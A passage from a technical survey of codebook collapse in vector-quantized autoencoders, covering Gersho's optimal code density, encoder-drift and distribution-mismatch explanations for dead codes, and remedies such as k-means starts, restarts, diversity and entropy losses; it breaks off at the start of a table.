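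For a large codebook, the least-error answer has a simple form. Let the data have $d$ dimensions and a smooth density $f$. A small cell of volume $V$ then receives a share $fV$ of the inputs, and its average squared error grows as $V^{2/d}$, so the cell's total contribution to the error is proportional to $f\,V^{1+2/d}$. Allen Gersho argued in 1979 that in the best codebook every cell contributes the same amount. The reason is that one more code helps most where the error per code is highest, so it pays to move codes there until the contributions are equal. Holding the product constant gives

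$$V \propto f^{-d/(d+2)}, \qquad \text{code density} \propto \frac{1}{V} \propto f^{\,d/(d+2)}, \qquad \text{cell probability} = fV \propto f^{\,2/(d+2)}.$$

Equal use would need a code density proportional to $f$. In one dimension, the density that minimises squared error is proportional to the cube root of $f$, which gives sparse regions many more codes than their share of the data. DeSieno faults plain competitive learning for favouring regions of low density, but this helps if the goal is the lowest squared error. In the simulations with 15 codes, equal use puts seven or eight codes below 0.19, and the least-error formula puts about four there. Some of what looked like slow progress towards equal use in the 32,000-input run may therefore have been progress towards the least-error density, though the codes that never won in the other runs were a failure by either standard.

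As $d$ grows, $d/(d+2)$ approaches 1 and the two aims converge. The table shows this for data spread over two regions of equal volume, one eight times as dense as the other. Using all codes equally puts eight times as many codes in the dense region at every $d$.

| Dimensions | Codes in the dense region per code in the sparse one, for least error | How much more often each dense-region code is chosen | Perplexity as a share of $K$ | Extra squared error if use is equal instead |
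|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 times | 87% | 238% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 times | 93% | 23% |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.5 times | 99% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 6.3 | 1.3 times | 99.7% | 0.04% |

In one or two dimensions, a good codebook should have a perplexity somewhat below $K$, and forcing it up to $K$ reduces accuracy. By eight dimensions, doing so hardly matters in this example.

Choy and Siu found a larger difference than the table suggests when they compared the frequency-sensitive rule with their own version, which replaces the win count with the code's accumulated error and so aims at Gersho's equal error contributions. The inputs were 16-dimensional, taken from 4 by 4 blocks of pixels in four photographs. Their version gave a higher signal-to-noise ratio for all four photographs at all six codebook sizes. With 32 codes, the lead was between 0.05 and 0.59 decibels. With 1,024 codes, it was 0.26 decibels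 for one photograph and about 1 decibel for the other three, which means that the frequency-sensitive codebooks had over 25% more squared error on those three.

The most likely explanation is that blocks of pixels don't fill all 16 dimensions. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so most blocks lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, where the two aims still differ. Flat patches are also far more common than any particular edge, so the density varies by much more than a factor of eight. The fourth photograph, "Baboon", is mostly fur, whose irregular texture should spread the blocks over more dimensions, and it has the smallest gap at 1,024 codes. The formula also assumes a codebook that is large relative to the detail in the data, and the largest codebooks here had only 16 training blocks per code. The law therefore depends on the number of dimensions the data actually occupies,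 which can be much smaller than the length of the vectors.

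## Why trained encoders leave codes behind: explanations from 2017 to 2026

Competitive learning and LBG worked on fixed data, whereas a VQ-VAE's encoder outputs move throughout training. A code can therefore start in a good position, with its share of the outputs assigned to it, and still lose all of them later.

Lu and colleagues prove in *Beyond Stationarity* that if the encoder's weights are fixed and the codebook's learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the usual update converges to a k-means solution, the kind of codebook that LBG produces. With the encoder fixed, a codebook that starts at such a solution stays there on average.

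### A code that loses its only encoder output

Suppose two codes lie on a line at 1 and 4, and two encoder outputs lie at the same points. The quantization error is zero, and the border between the two cells is at 2.5. One training step on the encoder moves the second output from 4 to 2.4. That output is now 1.4 from the first code and 1.6 from the second, so both outputs are assigned to the first code, which moves to their mean, 1.7. The border moves up to 2.85. The second code has no outputs assigned to it and stays at 4.

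The output left its old code when it crossed the border at 2.5, but it would now have to pass 2.85 to return. If the encoder stopped changing at this point, the codebook would stay as it is, with a total squared error of 0.98, even though codes at 1 and 2.4 would reduce the error to zero.

The speed of the move matters as much as its length. Suppose the output travels the same distance in four steps of 0.4, and after each step every code moves halfway to the mean of its outputs. The second code then moves from 4 to 3.8, 3.5, 3.15 and 2.775, and keeps its output throughout. So a code dies when its outputs cross the border before it can catch up, which depends on how fast the encoder moves relative to the codebook and how close together the codes are.

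### Bad starts and moving inputs

For several years researchers had remedies for dead codes but did not agree on the cause. In 2022, Takida and colleagues blamed the rule of always picking the nearest code, which gives distant codes no chance of being selected. *Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) still called the cause "not fully understood".

The simplest explanation, which carries over from competitive learning, is that codes die because they start far from the data. Huh and colleagues tested this in an image classifier with 1,024 codes of 512 numbers each. With random starting values, 6.8% of the codes were active. Starting the codes at a k-means solution for the encoder outputs raised that share to 81.4% and the classifier's accuracy from 59.3% to 67.0%. Poor initialization therefore accounted for most, but not all, of the collapse in this network.

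A second experiment in the same paper looks much worse. In the same type of network, again after a k-means start, more than 95% of the codes were unselected within a few training steps. The two results may be compatible. A similar run had a perplexity of only 32.4, so a few dozen codes probably received most of the assignments. The 95% figure comes from a sample of 2,048 encoder outputs, which would miss many rare codes that a larger sample would find.

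Huh and colleagues call the problem "internal codebook covariate shift", extending the term "internal covariate shift", which describes how a layer's inputs change as the layers before it train. An ordinary layer can adapt because every step sends gradients to all its weights, but a codebook receives gradients only for the codes the quantizer chose. It therefore takes longer to catch up, and one large encoder update can misplace many outputs at once. Chang and colleagues also link collapse to these sparse gradients.

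The loss makes this worse because it is lopsided. Huh and colleagues write the distance between the set of encoder outputs $P$ and the codebook $C$ as

$$D(P, C) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{z_i \in P} \min_{c_j \in C} d(z_i, c_j).$$

The average runs over encoder outputs, so a code with no outputs assigned to it contributes nothing. In the one-dimensional example, each output contributes 0.49 and the code stranded at 4 contributes 0. An average over codes would include 1.6² = 2.56 for that code, and training would then tend to bring it back toward the outputs.

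The codebook therefore splits into codes that follow the encoder outputs and codes that stay behind. Huh and colleagues expect some movement in any network, because common classification losses keep pushing the weights to grow even when the network already classifies well.

### The encoder-drift argument

Lu and colleagues narrow the explanation to the encoder. Their four-step argument in *Beyond Stationarity* assumes that the codebook is initialized with k-means, so that no code begins in the wrong place, and that each batch contains one input.

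1. The network processes an input $x_1$. The quantizer picks the code nearest to its encoder output, and the codebook loss moves that code alone.
2. The same training step changes the encoder's weights $\theta$ by some amount $\Delta\theta$. All inputs share these weights.
3. The encoder output for another input, $x_2$, therefore moves too, by approximately
$$E_{\text{new}}(x_2) - E_{\text{old}}(x_2) \approx J(x_2)\,\Delta\theta,$$
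where $J(x_2)$, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each number in the output changes per unit change in each weight.
4. The code that used to win $x_2$ has not moved. If the shift carries the output across the border of its cell, another code wins it, and the old code may never receive another update.

The size of the shift depends on how much the two inputs have in common. The weight change from the first input is $\Delta\theta = -\eta\,J(x_1)^\top g_1$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_1$ is the gradient of the loss at the first encoder output. Substituting this into step 3 gives

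$$E_{\text{new}}(x_2) - E_{\text{old}}(x_2) \approx -\eta\,J(x_2)\,J(x_1)^\top g_1.$$

The product of the two Jacobians is large when both outputs depend on the same weights in similar ways. (This expression is also the starting point for NS-VQ, the team's method for moving unchosen codes along with the encoder.)

An encoder output that sits exactly on its code crosses into a neighbouring code's cell once it moves more than half the distance between the two codes in the neighbour's direction. In the one-dimensional example, half the distance is 1.5 and the output moved 1.6, so it crossed. Codes lie closer together in a larger codebook, so the same encoder step moves more outputs into a different cell.

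The argument shows that drift can take an output away from its code. It gives weaker support for the claim that the code will die, because a code usually has many outputs. In a network that turns each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images into 256 tokens, a codebook of 65,536 codes has about 5,000 outputs per code, and all of them would have to leave. They may well leave together, since similar inputs have similar Jacobians and so their outputs tend to move in the same direction. Lu and colleagues seem to have become more cautious. *Beyond Stationarity*, from February 2026, calls the moving encoder the root cause of collapse, while *NSVQ*, from June, calls it "a key driver".

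### Two feedback loops

*VP-VAE* (Zhai, Ding and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens after the first imbalance in code use. Codes that the quantizer rarely picks receive few updates, so they fit the encoder outputs less well and become even less likely to be picked. Meanwhile, the encoder adapts to the codes it already uses. *Soft Convex Quantization* credits an earlier version of this idea to Kaiser and colleagues (2018), under the name "rich getting richer". Zhai and colleagues use this loop to motivate a method that trains without a codebook, but they don't test the loop separately.

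Under plain gradient descent, a code assigned a hundred encoder outputs in a batch moves much further than a code assigned one. The EMA update largely removes this advantage, because codes in steady use move by the same fraction of the remaining distance however many outputs they win. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* reports that, with 16,384 codes on ImageNet, usage was 2.5% for the gradient update and 14.5% for EMA. The feedback loop, in which codes that win more outputs move further and then win still more, predicts this increase. However, EMA also changes the speed of the whole codebook, and more than 85% of the codes still went unused.

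The second loop, in *NSVQ*, runs through the quantization error. The straight-through estimator gives the encoder a gradient that the decoder computed at the code $z_q$, not at the encoder output $z_e$. If $\varepsilon = z_q - z_e$ is the gap between them, the encoder's gradient is wrong by approximately

$$J^\top H\,\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the decoder's loss curves around the encoder output. Lu and colleagues reason that drift leaves codes behind, that the surviving codes then represent the outputs less accurately, that the larger gap makes the encoder's gradients worse, and that worse gradients cause more drift.

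The last step is the weakest, because the formula gives the error in the gradient, and an inaccurate gradient need not be a larger one. Huh and colleagues also found that the error rises sharply when the codebook collapses but then falls towards zero, because the commitment loss trains the encoder to produce outputs close to the few codes that remain. This kind of loop could therefore drive a network into collapse, but the network can be quite stable once it has collapsed.

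### Mismatch between codes and encoder outputs

In their two papers, from 2025 and 2026, Fang and colleagues argue that both collapse and unstable training occur because the codes and the encoder outputs have different distributions. In their first experiment, which involves no training, they scatter 10,000 encoder outputs evenly over one disk and 400 codes evenly over another, assign each output to its nearest code, and measure the result.

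| Position of the 400 codes | Usage | Perplexity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk of the same size, centre far from the outputs | 2% | 3.8 | 1.19 |
| Same disk as the outputs | 100% | 344.9 | 0.05 |
| Same centre, much smaller disk | 93.3% | 63.2 | 0.36 |
| Same centre, slightly smaller disk | 99.8% | 250.5 | 0.10 |
| Same centre, larger disk | 61.3% | 199.7 | 0.07 |
| Same centre, still larger disk | 45.3% | 151.5 | 0.08 |

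If the codes are spread over too small a disk, nearly all of them stay in use, but the outer ones are assigned far more than their share of encoder outputs and lie far from many of them. If the disk is too large, the outer codes go unused, but the error barely rises because the inner codes still cover the outputs well.

A theorem in both papers generalises this. If codes are drawn at random from some distribution, then as the numbers of outputs and codes grow, usage approaches 100% and the error approaches zero only if the codes and the outputs occupy the same region. Once codes are dense enough among the outputs that every output has one within a distance $r$, a code farther than $r$ from all outputs can never be the nearest to any of them. If part of the output region has no codes, the error there can't shrink to zero.

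The papers also cite a result on how densely the codes should fill that region, but they invert its exponent, giving $(d+2)/d$ instead of Gersho's $d/(d+2)$. The error hardly matters when the number of dimensions $d$ is large, because both fractions are then close to 1, and the papers' conclusion that codes should be distributed like the outputs still holds.

Either poor initialization or encoder drift can cause a mismatch between the codebook and the encoder outputs. Evidence that mismatched codebooks have dead codes therefore supports the drift account as much as it supports Fang and colleagues' account. They also write that the encoder outputs keep changing during training. In practice, the two accounts differ in the remedy they suggest. If mismatch is the whole problem, a penalty that keeps the two distributions alike should be enough, whatever caused them to separate.

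### Good and bad starts, with and without drift

Separating a bad start from drift requires experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed. No single paper tests all four combinations, but together the papers cover them.

| | Encoder outputs stay fixed | Encoder keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| **Codes start among the outputs** | Ordinary methods do well (Fang and colleagues) | 81.4% of codes active (Huh and colleagues); usage falls as training continues (Lu and colleagues) |
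| **Codes start elsewhere** | Ordinary methods do badly (Fang and colleagues) | 6.8% of codes active (Huh and colleagues) |

The left-hand column comes from a simulation that has no encoder. Fang and colleagues drew the "encoder outputs" from a fixed Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ in every coordinate, and drew the initial codes from the same distribution centred on zero. They trained the codebook with plain gradient descent, the EMA update and two newer methods. All four did well at $\mu = 0$ and badly at $\mu = 5$. Replacing the Gaussians with uniform distributions gave the same pattern.

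Nothing drifted in this simulation, so drift is not necessary for collapse. However, the codes started very far from the outputs. In eight dimensions, for example, a shift of 5 in every coordinate puts the centres of the codes and the outputs 14 apart, while a typical output lies only about 2.8 from its own centre. The few codes nearest to the outputs are selected for all of them and move in among them, while the rest go unused, like the stranded units of the 1980s.

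Fang and colleagues plotted codes and encoder outputs after training a network with 8,192 codes on photographs of faces. Under both the gradient update and EMA, most of the codes lay in a tight cluster near zero. Codes that had followed the encoder outputs for a while and then stopped being selected should be scattered where the outputs used to be. The cluster looks more like codes that started with small random values and stayed there because they were never selected.

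The toy demonstrations in *Beyond Stationarity* test the opposite case, in which the codes start well placed and the data then moves. Lu and colleagues drew 1,500 points and 16 codes from the same two-dimensional Gaussian, then moved the points in three ways while updating the codes to follow them. In the first, the whole cloud moved to a new centre at (10, 10). In the second, it expanded or, in a variant, shrank. In the third, it broke apart, with each point moving away according to the signs of its coordinates. The paper shows five snapshots of each run, in which the ordinary update leaves codes behind, but gives no usage figures.

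The codes started on the data, so a poor start can't explain why some were left behind. But the data in these demonstrations probably move much further in a single step than a real encoder's outputs do. In the first demonstration, the cloud covers a tenth of the remaining distance at every step, so its first move is 1.4 times its own standard deviation. Each winning code closes 30% of the gap to the mean of its points per step, so even a code that won every point would at one stage trail the centre of the cloud by about three standard deviations. The demonstrations therefore show what fast drift does but don't establish how common it is.

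The disk results also suggest that code usage should fall more when the encoder outputs shift or contract than when they expand. When the outputs expand, the codes occupy a disk that is too small, but nearly all of them stay in use. When the outputs contract, the codes occupy a disk that is too large, and when the outputs shift, the codes sit off to one side.

The best-controlled test is in the appendix of *NSVQ*. Lu and colleagues trained an autoencoder without a quantizer until it stopped improving. They then ran k-means on its encoder outputs, used the result as the codebook, and continued training with the quantizer in place. Codebook usage fell progressively, and the encoder outputs for a fixed set of images kept changing from one training step to the next. Poor initialization can't explain the drop in usage, because the codes started almost exactly at a k-means solution for the encoder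 outputs.

This shows that a good start is not enough, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of drift. Adding the quantizer also gives the decoder inputs it has never seen, and training on small batches with a constant learning rate keeps the codes moving even if the encoder is fixed. A matching run with a frozen encoder would show how much of the decline these account for. Lu and colleagues rely instead on their proof, which assumes a learning rate that shrinks over time. Fang and colleagues' result at $\mu = 0$ suggests that a fixed encoder would have lost few codes, but that result comes from artificial data.

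### Changing the batch size and the encoder's speed

If codes die because too few of them receive updates, larger batches should help. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu and colleagues trained a standard VQ-VAE with 64 codes on celebrity face photos at several batch sizes. rFID improved steadily as batch size increased, which they take as support for the drift account.

The experiment supports this explanation only weakly, because rFID doesn't measure codebook usage. In the same paper's comparison of methods with 64 codes of 64 numbers each, a network with the EMA update used every code and had an rFID of 159, while another used 66% of its codes and had an rFID of 24. The paper's encoder also turns each photograph into 4,096 outputs, an average of 64 per code, so most codes in use should receive updates even with a batch of one photograph. Larger batches also mean fewer and less noisy encoder steps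 for the same number of passes through the data, which could improve the pictures without affecting the codebook.

Lu and colleagues add that a batch containing the whole dataset would eliminate dead codes, since every code would receive an update at each step. The one-dimensional example is a counterexample. Both outputs take part in every step, but the second code still dies because its only output leaves between updates. Large batches help codes that keep some of their outputs, but not codes that lose all of them in a single encoder step.

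Huh and colleagues ran a related test by shrinking the images from 256 to 128 pixels in width and height, which gives the quantizer fewer outputs per batch. Performance fell by more than 20%. Smaller images are also harder to classify, so this result has the same ambiguity.

In a more direct test, reported in *NSVQ*, Lu and colleagues multiplied the encoder's learning rate by 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 and left the other settings alone. They measured how far the encoder's outputs moved for a fixed set of images, and the share of image positions whose nearest code changed between two checkpoints, which they call assignment churn. With the ordinary codebook update, higher learning rates moved the outputs further and increased churn, codebook usage collapsed, and rFID became much worse.

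This is the best evidence that encoder movement causes dead codes, because the researchers changed the movement directly. It doesn't distinguish the drift account from internal codebook covariate shift, which implies the same result, or from the mismatch account, since a faster encoder produces a larger mismatch. Nor does it distinguish the frequency loop from the error loop. Raising the learning rate tenfold can also destabilise a network in ways unrelated to its codebook.

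The second half of the experiment partly answers this last objection. Lu and colleagues repeated the runs with restarts and an extra loss that pulls nearby unchosen codes towards each output. At higher learning rates, the encoder still moved further and churn still rose, but usage and rFID hardly changed. If a high learning rate had ruined the network in some other way, it should have ruined these runs too. However, these runs don't separate the effects of the two additions, and restarts would revive a code whatever had caused it to die.

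Freezing the encoder late in training does not reverse codebook collapse. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, Lu and colleagues trained a network without restarts or the extra loss, froze the encoder once the commitment loss had stopped improving, and continued to train the codebook and decoder. Codebook usage ended at 36%. Likewise, in the one-dimensional example with the outputs fixed at 1 and 2.4, the first code stays at 1.7 and the second at 4, however long training continues.

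## Starting codes on the data and restarting dead ones (from 2020)

In the one-dimensional example, the code stranded at 4 stays there because the ordinary update moves only codes that the quantizer picks. A separate step has to move it back among the encoder outputs. Since 2020, researchers have chosen the starting codes from the data and overwritten codes that later go unused, much as LBG-U did for fixed data in 1997.

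### Where the first codes go

Random starting codes can fail simply because they are too long. Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models*, found that networks used more of the codebook when the codes were shorter vectors than the encoder outputs. The squared distance shows why:

$$\|z - e_j\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z\cdot e_j + \|e_j\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every code. If the codes are much longer than the outputs, the last term dominates and almost every output is assigned to the shortest code. If the codes are much shorter, the middle term determines the assignment, and outputs that point in different directions are assigned to different codes. The advantage of short codes is temporary, because a code that has moved out to its encoder outputs is then chosen over the codes still near zero. This fits the tight cluster of unused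 codes near zero that Fang and colleagues plotted.

Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues (2021) ran k-means on the first training batch for their audio codec, SoundStream, and used the cluster centres as the starting codebook. The codes therefore began close to the vectors they had to represent.

K-means can't place 1,024 codes at different points unless the first batch has at least 1,024 outputs, which is about 14 seconds of audio for this codec. In the ImageNet runs for *NSVQ*, Lu and colleagues used 65,536 codes and batches of 128 images with 256 tokens each, so one batch had only half as many outputs as codes. The encoder is also untrained at that point, and its outputs soon move. A k-means start still helped a great deal in the image classifier of Huh and colleagues, but it didn't help in codebooks built into language models.

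To let the encoder settle first, Gu and Diao (2024) trained the encoder and decoder of their speech codec, *ESC*, with the quantizers switched off, then switched on the codebooks, which they started at random values. At 9 kilobits a second, entropy efficiency was 97.9% with this pre-training and 86.5% without it. At 3 and 6 kilobits, the difference was at most 0.2 points. The codec adds codebooks as the bitrate rises, so the shortfall must lie in the codebooks that carry the last 3 kilobits, which used only about 63% of their capacity without pre-training.

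Pre-training also improved the sound, but it took 750,000 steps, compared with at most 400,000 for the rest of training, so the extra steps may explain part of that gain. However, Lu and colleagues saw codebook usage fall after similar pre-training, even with a k-means start. Gu and Diao's codec also looks up codes in fewer dimensions and compares only their directions, which may explain the difference.

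### Re-estimating the whole codebook

Łańcucki and colleagues went further and repeated the clustering while the encoder was still moving. Their method has four steps:

1. Train for a while without quantization, keeping a random sample of the encoder outputs.
2. Run k-means++ on the sample and use the cluster centres as the codebook.
3. Train with the quantizer, and at intervals cluster the sampled outputs again and replace the whole codebook.
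4. After a set number of steps, stop re-estimating and continue with the ordinary update.

K-means++ differs from plain k-means in that it picks its starting centres one at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. Suppose 99 outputs lie 0.1 from zero, one lies at 10, and the first centre is at zero. A uniformly random second pick would pick the outlier 1% of the time, while k-means++ would pick it 99% of the time. Rare kinds of output therefore have a good chance of getting their own code.

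Replacing every code does little harm as long as some code lies near each encoder output, because the decoder receives vectors rather than indices. However, re-estimation interferes with checkpoint averaging, which averages a network's weights over recent training steps, because the average then mixes unrelated positions of the same code. On CIFAR-10, the averaged networks did worse during re-estimation and then converged faster than the others.

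The table gives results for a speech recogniser and for an autoencoder with 4,096 codes trained on old Dutch handwriting. All rows except the first also include batch normalization, which rescales the encoder outputs and made little difference on its own.

| Codebook training | Speech: phoneme errors | Speech: perplexity | Handwriting: bits per pixel | Handwriting: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
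| Ordinary update | 16.9% | 16 | 0.213 | 322 |
| Higher codebook learning rate | 13.1% | 151 | 0.212 | 432 |
| EMA update | 10.5% | 62 | 0.207 | 1,118 |
| Re-estimation | 10.4% | 393 | 0.200 | 2,388 |
| Re-estimation and higher rate | 9.8% | 574 | 0.200 | 2,446 |

Re-estimation gave by far the highest perplexity in both tasks, but the effect on errors is less clear. In speech, the EMA update came within 0.1 points of re-estimation's error with less than a sixth of its perplexity. The EMA update also had lower error than the higher learning rate, which had more than twice the EMA update's perplexity.

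In the handwriting network, re-estimation raised the information per token by about 2.9 bits. Each token covers 128 pixels, so the saving of 0.013 bits per pixel comes to only about 1.7 bits per token. Łańcucki and colleagues suggest that the decoder may not be able to use all the extra information. On CIFAR-10, where they split each vector among several small codebooks, all the methods ended within 0.5% of each other.

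### Restart rules

Restarts leave working codes alone. *Jukebox* uses a simple version, which overwrites a code with a random encoder output from the current batch whenever its mean usage falls below a threshold. Zeghidour and colleagues adopted this idea and specified it in more detail. After each batch, their rule does the following for every code $i$:

1. Count the encoder outputs assigned to the code, $n_i$, and update the running count, $N_i \leftarrow 0.99\,N_i + 0.01\,n_i$.
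2. If $N_i$ is below 2, replace the code with an encoder output drawn at random from the current batch.

With the EMA update, a restart must change the running sum $m_i$ and the count $N_i$ as well as the code, because the update recomputes each code as $m_i / N_i$. Suppose the sum and count keep their old values, with $N_i = 1.9$, and the restarted code is chosen for one output in the next batch. The old position then keeps 99.5% of the weight, and the code moves almost all the way back to it. The new count must also start at 2 or more, or the restart rule will almost certainly overwrite the code again after the next batch.

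Zheng and Vedaldi's *Online Clustered Codebook* (2023) introduced a similar method, CVQ-VAE, which Reyhanian and Wiskott describe as online codebook learning that resets dead codes using encoder features. *Selftok* (2025) describes an image tokenizer from Huawei that restarts codes based on a running frequency instead of a count.

| Rule | When a code counts as dead | What replaces it | When the rule acts |
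|---|---|---|---|
| *Jukebox* | Mean usage below a threshold | Random encoder output | During training, from the current batch |
| Zeghidour and colleagues | Running count below 2 per batch | Random encoder output | During training, from the current batch |
| *Selftok* | Running frequency below 0.0125 divided by the number of codes | Random encoder output | During training, from the current batch |
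| Reyhanian and Wiskott | Fewer than 2 assignments in 10 batches | Average of recent encoder outputs | Over a sliding window |
| Lu and colleagues | No assignments in an epoch | Copy of a live code plus slight noise | After each epoch, until the encoder freezes |

*Jukebox* tested its restart rule on three separate autoencoders with 2,048 codes each, which compress music 8, 32 and 128 times. Restarts lowered the spectral error of the least compressed network from −21.1 to −23.0 decibels (lower is better) and left the other two unchanged, at −12.4 and −8.3. A shortage of updates doesn't explain this pattern, because the network that improved received about 260 encoder outputs per code in each batch, while the most compressed one received about 16.

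Networks without restarts could reach the same error and codebook usage, but they needed more training steps. They sometimes ended up with worse codes after a poor start. The 1.9 decibels may therefore partly reflect one unlucky run.

### How rare is dead?

Selftok has 32,768 codes, so its threshold is 0.0125 / 32,768, or about 3.8 in ten million, which is one eightieth of the average code's frequency. With hard choices, a code at the threshold would be used once in 2.6 million tokens, the number in 5,120 images at 512 tokens each. The running frequency has a decay of 0.99, so an average code that suddenly lost all its probability would take about 436 batches to reach the threshold.

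Selftok, however, computes a code's frequency by spreading each encoder output's assignment over all the codes according to cosine similarity, with a temperature of 0.1, rather than by counting how often the code is chosen. If this is the usual softmax, a code falls below the threshold only when its similarity to the outputs is typically about 0.44 lower than that of an average code. The rule can therefore miss dead codes that are close to the data, such as a code that is never chosen because a neighbouring code is always slightly more similar to the outputs.

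The SoundStream threshold is a fixed count, so its effect depends on the batch size. A batch needs 2,048 encoder outputs, or 27 seconds of audio, for 1,024 codes to average two assignments each. With less audio, some codes must fall below the threshold even if the quantizer uses all of them equally, and the rule keeps replacing codes that are still in use.

Later codebooks need much more audio. Zeghidour and colleagues use a random number of the codebooks for each training example, always starting from the first, so that one network can work at several bitrates. In a chain of eight, the last codebook is used for only an eighth of the examples on average, so it needs about 218 seconds of audio per batch.

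The rule in *NSVQ* is far more lenient. It replaces only codes that received none of the roughly 328 million tokens in an ImageNet epoch, an average of 5,000 per code. A dead code may therefore stay dead for about 10,000 training steps before the rule replaces it.

Reyhanian and Wiskott tried thresholds from 1 to 5 assignments per ten batches and found that 2 worked best. If a code receives five assignments per ten batches on average and they arrive independently, it falls below 2 in about 4% of ten-batch windows and below 5 in about 44%, so a threshold of 5 would keep overwriting a code that is rare but in regular use.

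### Restarts in one-level and two-level networks

Reyhanian and Wiskott's January 2026 experiment tested whether collapse explains the advantage of hierarchical networks, which store an image as two grids of tokens at different resolutions. They trained two networks on ImageNet for 300 epochs, one with a single 64 by 64 grid and one that added a coarser 32 by 32 grid.

They then measured three changes: starting the codes on encoder outputs from random training images, restarting little-used codes, and cutting the code length from 64 numbers to 16 while adding codes. Restarts reduced the reconstruction error of both networks. All three changes raised perplexity, meaning that assignments were spread more evenly over the codes.

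With all three in place, the two networks performed similarly. With 1,024 codes in total and eight numbers per code, the signal-to-noise ratio was 34.1 decibels for the single-level network and 34.5 for the hierarchical one. With 8,192 codes, the ratios were 35.3 and 35.8. The hierarchical network's ratio was 0.3 to 0.5 decibels higher in all eight settings.

Much of that lead may come from a larger bit budget. Reyhanian and Wiskott matched the total size of the codebooks, but the hierarchical network uses 5,120 tokens per image and the other uses 4,096. With 8,192 codes in total, the hierarchical network has 61,440 bits per image, about 15% more than the other's 53,248.

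### Codes that land in a crowd and codes that die again

Restarting a dead code at a random encoder output will most likely put it in a region with many outputs, which usually has many codes already. If 1% of the outputs are of a rare kind with no code nearby, there is a 60% chance that 50 restarts will all miss them. According to Gersho's formula, drawing codes in proportion to the data is nearly optimal when the data occupies many dimensions, but it puts too many codes in dense regions when the data occupies only a few.

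Copying a live code, as Lu and colleagues do, has a similar bias because their rule picks the source in proportion to its usage. The copy starts very close to the original and takes over part of its cell, like a split in LBG. This reduces the load on overused codes but never places a code far from the existing ones. Using an average of recent outputs can instead place a code where there are no outputs. For example, if the outputs form two clumps, at 0 and 10, their mean is 5.

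A restarted code can die again, because filling the codebook brings the codes closer together, and a smaller movement of an output can then leave a code unused. In the one-dimensional example, a restart would put the second code on its old output at 2.4, and the first code would return to its only remaining output, at 1. The quantization error would be zero again, but the codes would be 1.4 apart instead of 3. The second output would cross the border after moving 0.7, less than half the distance it needed the first time.

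The ablation on celebrity photos in *NSVQ* suggests that this happens in practice. With restarts alone, 82% of the codes were in use at the end, even though the rule had kept reviving dead ones. Some of the other 18% had probably died again, though some may have been rare codes that didn't appear in the evaluation images. Adding the extra loss that pulls nearby unchosen codes towards each output raised usage to 99%.

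### Treating the symptom

Lu and colleagues object that restart rules keep repairing dead codes while the encoder keeps moving and leaving more codes unused. They add a loss meant to act earlier, before a code stops receiving encoder outputs. On ImageNet, with 65,536 codes, usage was 1.4% and rFID 3.74 with neither the loss nor restarts. The loss alone raised usage to 99.1% and lowered rFID to 2.58. Adding restarts brought usage to 100% and rFID to 2.24.

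These runs show that the loss can prevent collapse without restarts. The ImageNet comparison has no run with restarts alone, so it is unclear how well they would have done without the loss. The second improvement in rFID is surprisingly large for 0.9% more codes. Restarts may have helped by splitting busy codes throughout training, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

Lu and colleagues keep restarts as a complement to their loss, and the formula for the loss explains why. The pull on an unchosen code shrinks exponentially with its squared distance from the output. At their temperature of 0.35, a code whose squared distance is 3.5 greater than another's gets about 1/22,000 of the other's weight. The loss can keep a nearby code from falling behind but has almost no effect on one already far away, whereas a restart works at any distance.

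Lu and colleagues measured large encoder drift at the start of training and less as the encoder approached convergence, so restarts may only need to keep codes in use until then. Łańcucki and colleagues likewise stop re-estimating the codebook after an early phase. Stopping too soon is risky, though, because a converged encoder doesn't revive dead codes.

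## Rewarding even use and matching the codebook to the data (from 2020)

Restarts act on a code only after it has fallen out of use. Researchers have also changed the training loss or the selection rule so that training itself brings more codes into use.

### The diversity loss

In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained a speech network on unlabelled recordings. For each hidden stretch of audio, the network has to pick out the true quantized vector from a set that also contains 100 distractors, taken from other hidden positions in the same recording. The quantizer takes one code from each of two 320-code codebooks, for 102,400 possible combinations. A linear layer scores every code and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the quantizer doesn't measure distances.

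This task has a degenerate solution, which *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024) describes: the network can map every input to the same quantized vector. Baevski and colleagues therefore added a diversity loss,

$$L_d = -\frac{H_1 + H_2}{640}, \qquad H_g = -\sum_{v} \bar p_{g,v}\,\log \bar p_{g,v},$$

where $\bar p_{g,v}$ is the probability of code $v$ in codebook $g$, averaged over the batch, and 640 is the number of codes in the two codebooks together. Each $H_g$ is the entropy of one codebook's averaged probabilities, so the loss is lowest when all 320 codes in each codebook are equally likely. It enters the total loss with a weight of 0.1.

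The diversity loss evens out the use of each codebook separately, so it can leave most combinations of codes unused. If the two codebooks always picked the same index, every code could have a frequency of 1/320 while only 320 of the 102,400 combinations occurred. *Wav2vec-C* (2021) reported that wav2vec 2.0 used 15% of the combinations, while its own network, which also has to reconstruct its input from the codes, used 100%.

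Because the diversity loss is computed from averaged probabilities, a network that gives every code a probability of 1/320 for every input also gets the best possible loss, although its choices carry no information about the audio.

### Confident choices, balanced on average

The penalty that researchers use with large image codebooks deals with this by adding a term for confidence. *Language Model Beats Diffusion* (2023), which introduced the MAGVIT-v2 tokenizer for images and video, writes it as

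$$L_{\text{entropy}} = \mathbb{E}\big[H(q(z))\big] - H\big(\mathbb{E}[q(z)]\big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the list of probabilities that the quantizer gives the codes for encoder output $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the batch. The left-hand term is the mean entropy of single choices, which is low when each output clearly belongs to one code. The right-hand term is the entropy of the mean choice, which is high when the batch as a whole uses the codes evenly.

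With two codes and two encoder outputs, the penalty works out as follows, in bits.

| Probabilities for output 1 | Probabilities for output 2 | Mean entropy of single choices | Entropy of the mean choice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
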